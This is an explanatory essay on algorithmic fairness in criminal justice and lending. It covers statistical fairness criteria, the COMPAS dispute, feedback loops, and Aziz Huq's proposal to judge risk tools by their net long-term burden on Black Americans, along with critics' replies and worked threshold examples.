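# Judging Algorithmic Fairness by Long-Term Effects on Disparities

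## Scores, thresholds and the usual tests of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer predictions treat groups of people justly when courts, banks, employers and other institutions act on them. Most of its tests compare groups at the moment of decision, looking at whom a lender approved or a judge detained and how often the predictions behind those decisions were wrong. A smaller body of work judges an algorithm by the long-term effect of its decisions on a disadvantaged group, or on the gap between that group and others. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed a legal version of this test in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019). He argued that a criminal justice algorithm should be accepted or rejected based on its long-term effect on racial stratification, meaning lasting differences between racial groups in wealth, status, safety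 and opportunity. The usual tests all start from a score, and whether a long-term test should replace or supplement them depends on what they measure.

A score is an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a defendant committing another crime. A program usually produces it by finding patterns in past cases whose outcome is known. The institution then picks a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest rule, which applies the same threshold to everyone. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), a standard textbook, shows that a threshold of one half minimises total errors, and that it should be higher if false alarms do much more harm than misses.

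Selection is a benefit in some settings and a burden in others. A bank lends money to the applicants it selects, while a court that selects a defendant as high risk may hold that person in jail until trial. A prediction of high risk can also lead to help. US federal probation officers use a risk score called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to guide efforts to reduce risk, and Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2018) that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint wherever it can. So a gap in selection rates (the share of each group selected) means little unless we know what happens to the people selected.

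### Four criteria

S is the score, D = 1 if the institution selects the person, Y = 1 if the person has the predicted outcome, and G is the person's group. The base rate is the share of a group with Y = 1.

Demographic parity, which Huq calls statistical parity, holds when selection rates are equal:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity is easy to check, but Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, so long as it approved the same percentage of each group. They add that the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups.

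Their own proposal was equal opportunity. Among people who would repay, the chance of getting the loan should not depend on the group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This quantity is the true positive rate. Its counterpart, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the institution selects anyway, and the corresponding criterion is

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

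Hardt and colleagues use the term "equalized odds" when both the true positive rate and the false positive rate are equal across groups. Which rate matters more to the people affected depends on the setting. In lending, the applicants with a grievance are those who would have repaid but were refused a loan, so the true positive rate matters more. In detention, the false positive rate matters more because it measures how often defendants who would have stayed out of trouble are jailed.

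Calibration concerns the score, not the decision. It holds when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version of calibration also requires the score to match the actual rate of the outcome, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6 have it. Calibration matters in practice because if a 0.6 meant different things for different racial groups, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat equal scores differently by race.

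All four are decision-time criteria: they compare groups on one set of decisions without asking what the decisions later cause.

### An example with two bands

Suppose a court uses a score with only two bands, high and low, and detains everyone in the high band. If everyone were released, 60% of people in the high band and 20% of those in the low band would reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The groups differ only in how many of their members fall in each band.

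| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High band | 50 (30 reoffend, 20 do not) | 20 (12 reoffend, 8 do not) |
| Low band | 50 (10 reoffend, 40 do not) | 80 (16 reoffend, 64 do not) |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Detention rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |
| True positive rate | 30 of 40, or 75% | 12 of 28, or 43% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, but it fails the other three criteria by a wide margin. Among people who would not have reoffended, members of group A are three times as likely to be jailed as members of group B.

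The court could equalise detention rates at 20% by releasing 30 of group A's 50 high-band members at random. The false positive rates would then be close, at 13% in group A and 11% in group B. But the true positive rate in group A would drop to 30%, below group B's 43%, and 30 people in group A would go free while everyone in group B with the same score was detained. Alternatively, the court could leave group A alone and raise group B's false positive rate to 33% by also detaining 20 people from group B's low band, 16 of whom would not have reoffended. The true positive rates would still differ (75% in group A and 57% in group B), and now 60% of the detainees in group A would have reoffended, against 40% in group B. It is hard to see who gains from this second change, since nobody in group A is better off and the extra detainees come from the group that had the lower false positive rate.

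### Why the criteria conflict

None of this comes from an unlucky choice of numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the identity behind it. Let p be the base rate, FPR and TPR the false and true positive rates, and PPV (the positive predictive value) the share of selected people who have the outcome. Then in any group

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

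For group A this gives a false positive rate of (0.40/0.60) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.75 = 0.33, and for group B (0.28/0.72) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.43 = 0.11. Chouldechova calls having the same PPV in both groups predictive parity. If predictive parity holds and the true positive rates are equal but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the high-risk label is never wrong or the true positive rates are zero.

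Calibration implies predictive parity when a score has only two bands. With more bands, a calibrated score can fail predictive parity because the people above the threshold may be distributed differently across the bands in each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about the scores themselves, without a threshold. They combined the stricter form of calibration with two balance conditions, which require the groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome and also among people who do not. The two-band score fails both conditions, because reoffenders average 0.50 in group A and 0.37 in group B, while people who do not reoffend average 0.33 in group A and 0.24 in group B.

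A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let u be the average score of people in the group with the outcome and v the average score of everyone else in it. Then p·u + (1 − p)·v = p, which rearranges to v / (1 − u) = p / (1 − p). If two groups share the same u and the same v, they must have the same base rate, unless u = 1 and v = 0, in which case the left side is undefined and the score predicts every outcome perfectly. A score can therefore meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and that the result applies to human judges as well as software.

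The designer of an algorithm therefore has to choose between these tests of fairness, and greater accuracy won't remove the choice unless the predictions are perfect. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, reads the theorems as a sign of a deeper conflict between ideas of equality. That seems right, because a person who thinks equal risks deserve equal treatment would disagree about justice with one who thinks the innocent of every group deserve equal protection, even without the theorems.

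### The COMPAS dispute

The public learned of the conflict through COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product that rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts across the United States have used it in bail and parole decisions. Northpointe, which later traded as equivant, made COMPAS. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire play no part in the risk score, though accounts often count them all as inputs.

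In May 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, wrote that the score was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of everyone rated in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept only the people rated before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 (the company's medium and high bands) as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) had been rated higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had been rated low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

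Northpointe rejected the conclusion outright in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a rating meant the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own tables support this fairly well. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The company also criticized the choice of samples, which ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended. That dispute matters less, since both sides' main figures can be true together. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in these data reoffended. Given those base rates and roughly equal PPVs, Chouldechova's identity implies that the error rates must be unequal.

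Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates persisted when the cut-off was raised from 4, which some critics thought too low, to 7. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Chouldechova also calculated that if the Black false positive rate were lowered to the white level while the PPVs were kept equal, the score would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%.

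Arrest is a poor measure of crime when police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the base rates will be wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important error in the data sets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Percentages from these data are best treated as approximate, but the conflict remains under any correction that leaves the base rates unequal.

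Chouldechova also tied the error rates to punishment. Suppose a higher-risk rating brings a long penalty and any other rating a short one. Then, among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants receive a longer average penalty than white defendants. The extra penalty equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, if a higher-risk rating added twelve months, the extra penalty would average about two and a half months. This is a real harm, though it is still one measured at sentencing. Huq thinks neither side's way of counting false positives can settle whether such a tool is racially just.

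### What the tests leave out

None of these figures measures how a rating later affected the person who received it, or anyone else. The standard mathematical set-up excludes such effects because, as Barocas and colleagues explain in their chapter *Classification*, it assumes that acting on a prediction cannot change the outcome. They add that this assumption often fails. For example, a college that predicts a student will drop out may offer help that keeps the student enrolled.

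A feedback loop occurs when decisions change the people or data that later decisions depend on. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on the subject and sorted the loops into five types based on which part of the process the decision alters, and all five can occur in lending.

The sampling feedback loop changes who applies. If a bank or college turned down most applicants from a group last year, fewer may apply this year, and in the extreme case none will. In the individual feedback loop, the decision changes the person's circumstances, such as a borrower's ability to repay the next loan. The feature feedback loop changes only the person's record. Repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it, which is one way that equal lending rates can hurt the group they were meant to help. The machine learning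 (ML) model feedback loop changes the data used to retrain the model. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it approved, and police record crime mostly where they patrol. In the outcome feedback loop, the decision affects the outcome being predicted, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely.

Some feedback loops arise because people deliberately react to a decision rule. Pagan and colleagues call these loops adversarial, although the reaction may be ordinary effort. If a college publishes its admission rule, applicants can study harder and become better prepared, which is an individual loop. They can also drill for the entrance test and learn nothing else, which changes only the features that the college sees. How much people invest in themselves therefore depends partly on what they expect the decision-maker to reward.

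A feedback loop can worsen or reduce disparities, depending on its mechanism. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where people who received no recommendation left and the mix of current users determined who replaced them. The group with less interest in the content shrank from 504 members to 89. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and the feature loop corrected the error as clicks accumulated.

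Whether better data would help also depends on the type of loop. If a loop distorts the record, more careful measurement can in principle correct it. Better measurement doesn't fix an individual loop, because the person really has changed and the record may be accurate. If an earlier refusal left an applicant poorer, they may be a worse risk the second time. A score that reflects this is calibrated, and nothing in the second round of decisions shows that the first round caused the risk.

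## Huq's test: the net burden on the disadvantaged group

Jailing a father also affects his children, his partner and sometimes his neighbours. None of the usual fairness tests includes these effects, but Huq built his test around them. He argues that American criminal justice keeps Black Americans in a subordinate position partly by harming people who have done nothing wrong. He therefore proposes judging a criminal justice algorithm by the harm it does to Black people as a group, minus the benefits it brings them. He writes only about Black and white Americans, which he admits is a simplification.

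### How criminal justice widens racial gaps

Huq names four causes. For more than a century, public figures have used claims about Black criminality to justify harsh policing and to deny Black people social services. Police stop and arrest Black people more often, yet protect them less. Police, prosecutors, judges and even public defenders tend to treat Black suspects more harshly than white ones. And arresting or imprisoning a Black person does more harm to other people than arresting or imprisoning a white person does. Huq's argument about algorithms relies mostly on this spillover cost (harm that a decision does to people other than its subject).

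Huq cites studies from 2009 and 2013 which found that about one in eight Black men in their twenties was in prison or jail on any given day, and that 69% of Black high school dropouts went to prison at some point in their lives, compared with 15% of white dropouts. One in four Black children had a parent behind bars at some point. Huq also relies on the sociologists Sara Wakefield and Christopher Wildeman, who linked the imprisonment of a Black parent to a 49% increase in infant mortality and found no such increase among white families.

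Other spillovers affect people who have no relative in prison. In New York, researchers found that seeing police use force in a stop with little justification can lead people to avoid dealing with government. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy described a "racial tax" on Black men who have never had contact with the police, because officers and other citizens treat their race as a sign of criminality. Huq thinks later research on hiring, housing and credit has confirmed Kennedy's account.

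Much of this evidence is correlational. Families that lose a parent to prison were often poorer and less healthy beforehand, so prison may not have caused the increase in infant mortality. Some children may be better off when a violent parent leaves. The racial tax is harder to attribute to any one algorithm, since it would persist for years even if every court changed its threshold. There is fairly good evidence that spillovers exist and fall unequally, but much weaker evidence of their size, and setting a threshold requires an estimate of their size.

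Huq also argues that much of the burden does not improve public safety. He cites an estimate that cutting incarceration from its 2009 level to its 1984 level, and spending the savings on police, would prevent about 130,000 violent crimes a year. He suspects that governments generally overestimate the benefits of coercion and underestimate its harms. If so, the first reform is to use less coercion, whether or not an algorithm is involved.

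### Counting costs and benefits for one group

Under the test, an algorithm raises a racial equity problem if the resulting policy harms the minority group more than it helps. The main benefit is crime prevention. Huq assumes that most crime happens within racial groups, so Black residents benefit most when a court detains a dangerous Black defendant. A tool could therefore pass the test even if courts using it detained Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants.

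The test can support harsher treatment of the disadvantaged group. Some Black politicians and police chiefs once supported heavy policing of Black people because they thought it would protect Black communities. Huq believes they were wrong on the facts, but accepts that their argument would have justified a lower threshold for Black suspects if they had been right.

For the same reason, Huq treats demographic parity only as evidence. Comparing detention rates shows whether the minority carries more of the burden than the majority, but not whether either group gains anything in return. If a court needlessly detains 20% of each group, it satisfies demographic parity and harms both. A gap in detention rates is a reason to check for a net burden, which requires weighing the harms of detention to the minority against its benefits to them.

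Huq sees his principle as distantly related to the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities in wealth and income should benefit the least favoured, though he applies his own only to criminal justice. He gives officials' motives little weight. He thinks that racially unequal treatment is probably common, but that a system free of prejudice would still deepen racial stratification.

Huq also argues that doing better than the judges it replaces is not enough to make an algorithm fair. He points out that Jim Crow followed slavery, and nobody should praise it for being an improvement. This is a sound reason not to call a slightly better tool fair, but it is less help to a court that has to choose between the tool and the judge. A tool that halves an unjust burden may still fail the test, but refusing to use it leaves the whole burden in place.

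### Why Huq sets false positive rates aside

The two sides of the COMPAS dispute measured false positives differently, one as a share of people who did not reoffend and the other as a share of people rated high risk. Huq rejects both measures for four reasons.

An official who detains a defendant can't know whether that defendant would have reoffended, and Huq doubts that we should fault a decision based on information nobody had at the time. This is fair to the official, but it is a weaker objection to comparing the groups' false positive rates, because past cases show roughly how often a tool flags harmless people in each group. A court can find this out before adopting the tool.

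He then observes that American law allows many false positives. A police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone in the street, and federal bail law leaves judges wide room for error. Since the law allows so many mistaken stops, Huq sees little basis for objecting when they fall somewhat unequally. This is his least convincing reason, because people can accept mistaken stops for the sake of safety and still object when most of them fall on one race.

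His third reason is mathematical. When two groups differ in their distribution of risk, a single threshold produces unequal false positive rates. He borrows an example in which police search anyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Every white person has either a 1% or a 75% chance, and every Black person has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Of the people searched, 25% of the white people and 50% of the Black people are carrying nothing. The police could equalise these figures only by also searching white people who are almost certainly innocent. In other cases, where the threshold is already set so that the benefits to Black residents equal the harms, moving it in either direction would leave them worse off.

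Huq's last reason, which he considers the most important, is that coercion does harm whether or not the prediction behind it was right. A child whose father goes to prison loses him either way, and detaining a guilty Black suspect can still reinforce the public's belief in Black criminality. So he counts the harm from every detention, and credits accurate predictions with the crimes they prevent. He concedes that a high share of false positives means law-abiding members of the minority bear a burden for everyone else's safety. That may matter morally, he says, but he isn't convinced that it measures racial equity. The philosopher Robert Long also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020).

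### Hellman's defence of error rates

The law professor Deborah Hellman replied to Huq in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She separates what we should believe from what we should do. In one of her examples, a family finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely but gives the baby rabies shots because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a judge can use a score that is equally accurate across groups to decide how confident to be about each defendant, but whether the judge treats defendants fairly depends on how the judge weighs the two kinds of mistake.

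Hellman thinks fairness requires weighing false positives against false negatives in the same way for each race. She compares the races by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses). On ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if someone had decided that releasing a dangerous person was worse than jailing a harmless one if the defendant was Black, and the reverse if the defendant was white.

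She concedes that this appearance can mislead. In the earlier example with two bands, the court applied one threshold to everyone, yet the ratio was about 1.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B because more of group A fell in the high band. So Hellman treats unequal ratios as a warning of unfairness, not proof of it. They give a court an extra reason to check whether police records exaggerate one group's offending and whether the court itself is adding to an earlier injustice. For example, a parole board might correctly find that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If it keeps them in prison for that reason, it harms them a second time because of what someone else did to them.

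Hellman objects to Huq by imagining an exam that gives many well-prepared men a C. Unprepared men who never took the exam then face less competition for jobs, because men still compete mostly with other men. She thinks nobody would say this benefit makes the exam fair to men. In her view, greater safety for Black residents likewise can't make up for unfairness to Black defendants.

The analogy is imperfect because the unprepared men gain from the exam's mistakes, whereas residents gain nothing when a court jails someone harmless, and Huq's sum counts such a detention as a pure loss. But her main point still holds. A harmless defendant in jail isn't compensated by the safety of strangers, and adding up costs and benefits by race treats him as though he were. The economist Maximilian Kasy, in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), wants researchers to study how automated decisions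 affect welfare both across groups and within them, which would at least make these losses visible.

Huq asks whether a policy leaves Black Americans worse off, while Hellman asks whether it treats the people it scores fairly compared with one another. A tool could pass either test and fail the other, and it seems reasonable to require both.

### Where the threshold should go

Huq makes his argument about thresholds in words and with a graph, but a formula makes it easier to check. Let r be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released, b the harm that detention prevents if the defendant would have committed one, c the direct cost of detention, and s its spillover cost. Detention does more good than harm when

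r × b > c + s

so the threshold is

r* = (c + s) / b

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of harm.

| | Minor offence | Serious offence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (b) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Direct cost (c) | 20 | 200 |
| Spillover cost (s), majority | 0 | 0 |
| Spillover cost (s), minority | 15 | 15 |
| Threshold, majority | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Threshold, minority | 0.35 | 0.215 |

The spillover harm raises the minority's threshold from 20% to 35% for the minor offence, but by only one and a half percentage points for the serious one. This is why Huq wants a single threshold for crimes such as murder, sexual assault and armed robbery, and two thresholds for lesser ones such as public order offences.

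With separate risk thresholds for Black and white defendants, a court deciding on a minor offence would jail a white defendant with a 30% risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk. Huq defends this on the grounds that the two detentions have different consequences. Releasing the Black defendant adds 30 in expected harm from crime but avoids 35 in harm from detention. He compares this to affirmative action in university admissions, which he considers harder to justify because a diverse student body is a less urgent goal than a less unequal society. He expected American courts to object to racial thresholds, and suggested that thresholds based on social and economic disadvantage might sometimes have much the same effect.

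Huq applies the formula to the marginal person, the lowest-risk person the court detains, rather than to the group's totals. Take group A from the two-band example, in which 50 people have a 60% risk and 50 have a 20% risk, and use the minority's figures for the minor offence. Each high-band detention produces a net gain of 25 (60 − 35), and each low-band detention a net loss of 15 (20 − 35). If the court detains all 100 people, the group still gains 500, so a test based on totals would approve the policy. But detaining only the high band would gain 1,250, so the totals test would allow the court to jail 50 people whose detention leaves the group worse off.

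The gap between the two thresholds equals the difference in spillover costs divided by b. The case for a single threshold in serious crime therefore depends on s staying small as b grows. This is doubtful, because courts impose longer detention for serious crimes, and a child whose father is away for ten years presumably suffers more than one whose father is away for a week. If spillovers rose tenfold along with the other costs, the minority's threshold for the serious offence would be (200 + 150)/1,000, which is 0.35 again. Huq's most striking evidence on spillovers concerns the children of prisoners, so it applies to serious crime at least as much as to minor crime.

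### How well the assumptions hold

Huq cites a 1987 study to support the assumption that most crime is intraracial. More recent figures, which Hellman cites in a footnote, are weaker evidence for it. In federal surveys of crime victims from 2012 to 2015, only 51% of violent victimisations involved a victim and an offender of the same race or ethnicity. The surveys include simple assault but not homicide. FBI data for 2018 show that most murders of Black and white victims were intraracial, so the assumption is much better supported for murder than for violence in general. The 51% figure also covers all groups together, whereas the formula uses the share of harm by Black offenders that falls on Black victims.

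The difference matters because Huq counts only the benefits that reach the minority. Suppose half of the harm prevented would have fallen on other groups. The minority's benefit from preventing the minor offence drops from 100 to 50, and the threshold at which the minority breaks even rises from 0.35 to 0.70. For the serious offence it rises from 0.215 to 0.43, more than double the majority's threshold. If 90% of the harm would have fallen on the minority, the thresholds are 0.39 and 0.24, close to the originals. Huq acknowledges that his analysis would be more complex if the minority did not receive most of the benefits, but he doesn't work out how much would change.

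He also assumes that preventing a crime benefits both groups equally. But crime has spillovers too, and a test that counts the spillovers of punishment should also count those of crime. A shooting frightens neighbours, closes shops and affects children who saw it. Residential segregation concentrates these harms in Black neighbourhoods, as it does the harm of imprisonment. If preventing a minor offence were worth 175 to the minority instead of 100, the minority's threshold would be 35/175, or 0.20, the same as the majority's.

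Huq considers the objection that detention harms white defendants more because they tend to have better-paid jobs to lose. In the formula, a direct cost of 35 for white defendants would make the two thresholds for the minor offence equal. Huq replies that it would be perverse to discount harm to Black people because they are poorer, and that ability to pay is a bad measure of welfare. He also expects Black families to have less savings and support to help them cope with a detention. These are good replies, but they show that c and s depend on moral judgments about what counts as a cost, as well as on data.

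Most of the data needed for Huq's test are missing. Huq says that existing risk tools estimate the benefits of coercion but not its costs, and that there is little evidence on the costs and benefits of even common practices such as street stops and bail denials. He calls filling this gap a massive task. The threshold depends heavily on what researchers would find. For the minor offence, spillover costs between 0 and 30 give thresholds between 0.20 and 0.50. Huq argues that this ignorance is part of the injustice, because governments have never bothered to measure what their policies do to minority communities. That is a strong argument for collecting the data, but a court can't use it to set the threshold in the meantime.

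A threshold also does not determine what happens to people, because a judge may detain a defendant whom the tool would release, or release one whom it would detain. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with real outcomes, and that assessing its harms requires studying the organisation that uses it. His argument supports Huq's focus on consequences, but it also means that choosing the right formula does not guarantee the intended outcome.

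### Two hard cases

Huq discusses two situations in which his principles conflict. In one, a policy benefits both groups but benefits the minority less. If the majority gains 30 and the minority gains 10, the minority bears no net burden, but the gap between the groups grows by 20. Huq would judge such policies case by case, weighing the size of the gain against the increase in stratification. He thinks it is usually best to keep the policy and offset that increase with other measures.

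This answer seems sensible, but it exposes an ambiguity in the proposal. Huq says we should judge algorithms by their long-term effects on racial stratification, which means the gap between groups. His working test, however, compares burdens and benefits for one group. The two standards usually give the same result when a policy harms the minority. They can conflict when a policy helps everyone unequally, and his answer then depends on another agency adopting the offsetting measures.

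In the other case, Huq imagines a national security policy that protects most people by placing crushing burdens on a very small ethnic or religious minority. The majority gains more than the minority loses, so a simple sum of welfare would favour the policy. Huq would generally reject it because it burdens a disadvantaged group to make others safer. He might make an exception if forgoing the policy would be catastrophic for everyone, but he can't think of a plausible example.

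Huq expects such conflicts to be rare in crime control because most crime is intraracial. The victim surveys make this less certain. Suppose half of the harm that detention prevents would have fallen on other groups. Detaining a minority defendant with a 50% risk of a minor offence then prevents an expected harm of 50, of which 25 would have fallen on the minority, but imposes a burden of 35 on the minority. Society as a whole gains 15, but the minority loses 10. The same conflict arises for every minority defendant with a risk between 35% and 70%, so it could be common. Huq's principle would then require courts to release many people whose detention would do more good than harm overall, and some of the resulting victims would belong to other groups. Someone could defend that choice, but not by claiming that racial equity and efficiency nearly always agree.

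### Objections to predicting risk at all

Mayson argues that the problem lies in prediction itself, which she compares to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate method, whether a computer or a judge, will predict that police will arrest Black people more often in the future. Removing inputs that correlate with race, or adjusting the predictions until they are equal, only distorts the reflection of the past, and going back to judges' intuition makes it less clear.

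Mayson doesn't direct this argument at Huq, and suggests that her prescriptions and his may be complementary. His concern is how to allocate coercion, and using two thresholds would not change the scores. But her criticism of the data affects his test. He sets biased data aside to study the thresholds on their own, though in practice most tools predict arrests. Suppose heavy policing gives a Black defendant a score of 0.40 when the true risk is 0.30. The defendant is above the minority's threshold of 0.35 and goes to jail, which is a net burden on the group. Huq's two thresholds are meant for lesser crimes, where police have the most discretion over whom to arrest. Mayson thinks that if no data fairly represent the serious crimes that matter, the state has no basis for predicting them, and that predicting "any arrest" is not an acceptable substitute.

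Her proposal to respond to risk with support, where possible, would also change the calculation. If a high score led to drug treatment that placed a burden of 5 on the defendant and none on other people, the threshold for the minor offence would be 0.05 for everyone, provided the treatment worked as well as detention. The racial difference would disappear because the treatment would have no spillovers. Hellman agrees that responding with support would make unequal error rates less troubling, but expects practical and political obstacles.

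Jessica Eaglin makes a more radical criticism in *Racializing Algorithms* (2023). Legal scholars disagree about whether designers should ignore race or take it into account, and she cites Huq's multiple thresholds as an example of the second approach. In her view, both sides treat race as a fixed fact about people, when law and society create racial categories and give them their meaning. Using race in a tool gives designers and data collectors the power to decide who belongs to which category. She also fears that treating race as a stable input makes the inequality in the data look natural and beyond remedy.

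Huq has a partial answer, since he doesn't regard the inequality as natural. He attributes much of the difference in crime rates to segregation and concentrated disadvantage, which he traces to government policy and thinks governments could reverse. He cites an estimate by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey and colleagues that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents reduce the murder rate by 9%. But he has no real answer to the practical problem of classification. A court with two thresholds must record each defendant's race, and a defendant with a 30% risk of a minor offence would be jailed or released depending on the race recorded.

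Eaglin also criticises Mayson for treating the biased judge as the main alternative to the algorithm. This makes racism look like individual prejudice that technology can correct, and draws attention away from other reforms, such as investment in institutions of care. The criticism applies less to Huq, who refuses to accept a tool merely because it improves on judges. Eaglin doesn't think that abolishing the tools would be enough either, since the assumptions about race that made them attractive would remain. She wants legal scholars to confront those assumptions directly, and admits that this may not satisfy readers looking for a legal fix. It won't help a court that has to decide this year whether to use a risk score, but that court could at least use Huq's test to identify which burdens and benefits to measure.

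## What to measure, over what period, and what a long-run test leaves out

A "long-term effect on disparities" can mean a change in the gap between two groups, in how well the worse-off group does, or in the net burden on that group. Huq's principle concerns the gap, but his working test measures the net burden, so policies that help both groups unequally were a hard case for him. Policies can rank differently on these three measures, so anyone who proposes a long-run test has to choose among them.

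### Gap, level and net burden

Suppose researchers score the welfare of two groups of equal size, A at 50 and B at 70, and a government is considering three policies.

| | Change for A | Change for B | A afterwards | B afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Policy 1 | +5 | +12 | 55 | 82 | 27 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | −10 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Policy 3 | +3 | −2 | 53 | 68 | 15 |

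Someone who cares about group A's level would choose policy 1, and someone who cares about the gap would choose policy 2. All three policies pass a test of no net burden, because none of them leaves A worse off than it started. Ranking them by A's net gain would give the same order as ranking them by A's level, since A starts from 50 in every case. A net-burden test can therefore rule policies out, but the government needs another standard to choose among those that pass.

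The table is based on the assumption that nothing would have changed without a policy. If A would have risen to 57 anyway, policy 1 leaves it 2 points worse off, even though a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 5.

The gap can be a difference or a ratio. A policy that added 5 points to A and 6 to B would widen the difference from 20 to 21 points but raise A's score from 71% to 72% of B's. An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the results can report whichever is more convenient.

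### Levelling down

Policy 2 helps nobody, and it has the smallest gap only because it takes 10 points from B. This illustrates what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then harming the better-off is an improvement in one respect even when no one gains. An egalitarian can reasonably reply that policy 2 is better in that respect but worse overall. In that case, the gap is not a complete test, because it has to be weighed against welfare.

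Another option is to give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, without treating the gap as bad in itself. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), by the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, includes a measure of this kind. It raises each person's welfare to a power below 1, so that a point counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. With square roots, the two groups' scores add up to 15.4 with no policy, 16.5 under policy 1, 14.8 under policy 2 and 15.5 under policy 3. Policy 2 is now worse than doing nothing. Policy 1 comes first on any measure that counts gains to both groups, because it leaves each group better off than the alternatives do.

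The gap may still matter because of its effects on people. If the scores were incomes and both groups were bidding for the same houses, members of A might live worse with 55 when the other group has 82 than with 53 when it has 68. A complete measure of welfare would include that harm, so policy 1 would be worth less than 5 points to A. People who judge a policy by the gap and people who judge it by A's level therefore disagree partly about whether the score already includes the harm the gap causes. A score taken soon after the decision probably doesn't include it.

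### How long, and for whom

Suppose a policy leaves group A 4 points worse off in each of its first three years and 3 points better off in each year after that. The running total is −6 after five years, zero after seven and +9 after ten, so an evaluator would reject the policy at five years but approve it at ten. Discounting can also change the ten-year result, which is a small net gain at a rate of 10% a year and a net loss at 15%.

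Adding up effects across years also hides who bears the early losses. A man jailed in the first year doesn't benefit when his neighbour gains in the tenth year. When early harm is severe and hard to reverse, as with prison or the loss of a home, it seems wrong to let equal later gains to other people cancel it out. A separate limit on early harm would be a better safeguard than a high discount rate.

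A longer period captures effects that a short one misses, such as those on children, but it also gives other causes more time to act. By the tenth year, schools, wages and policing will all have changed, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of one algorithm.

In Kasy and Abebe's guide to auditing algorithms, the auditor must decide which outcomes matter to people's welfare, how to measure inequality or welfare, and which population to study before estimating anything. The population is often much larger than the set of people the algorithm scores, so the auditor multiplies the average effect on those people by their share of the population. If a tool lowers the measured outcome by 10 points for one in fifty members of a group, the group's average falls by only 0.2 points. Serious harm to a few thousand people can therefore go unnoticed in a comparison of whole groups.

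A tool that helps Black Americans on average could still burden another minority, or burden Black men while helping Black women. Group A's average gain of 3 points under policy 3 might come from half its members gaining 13 points and the other half losing 7. Kasy and Abebe recommend reporting effects across the whole distribution, for example at every percentile, which would reveal such a split.

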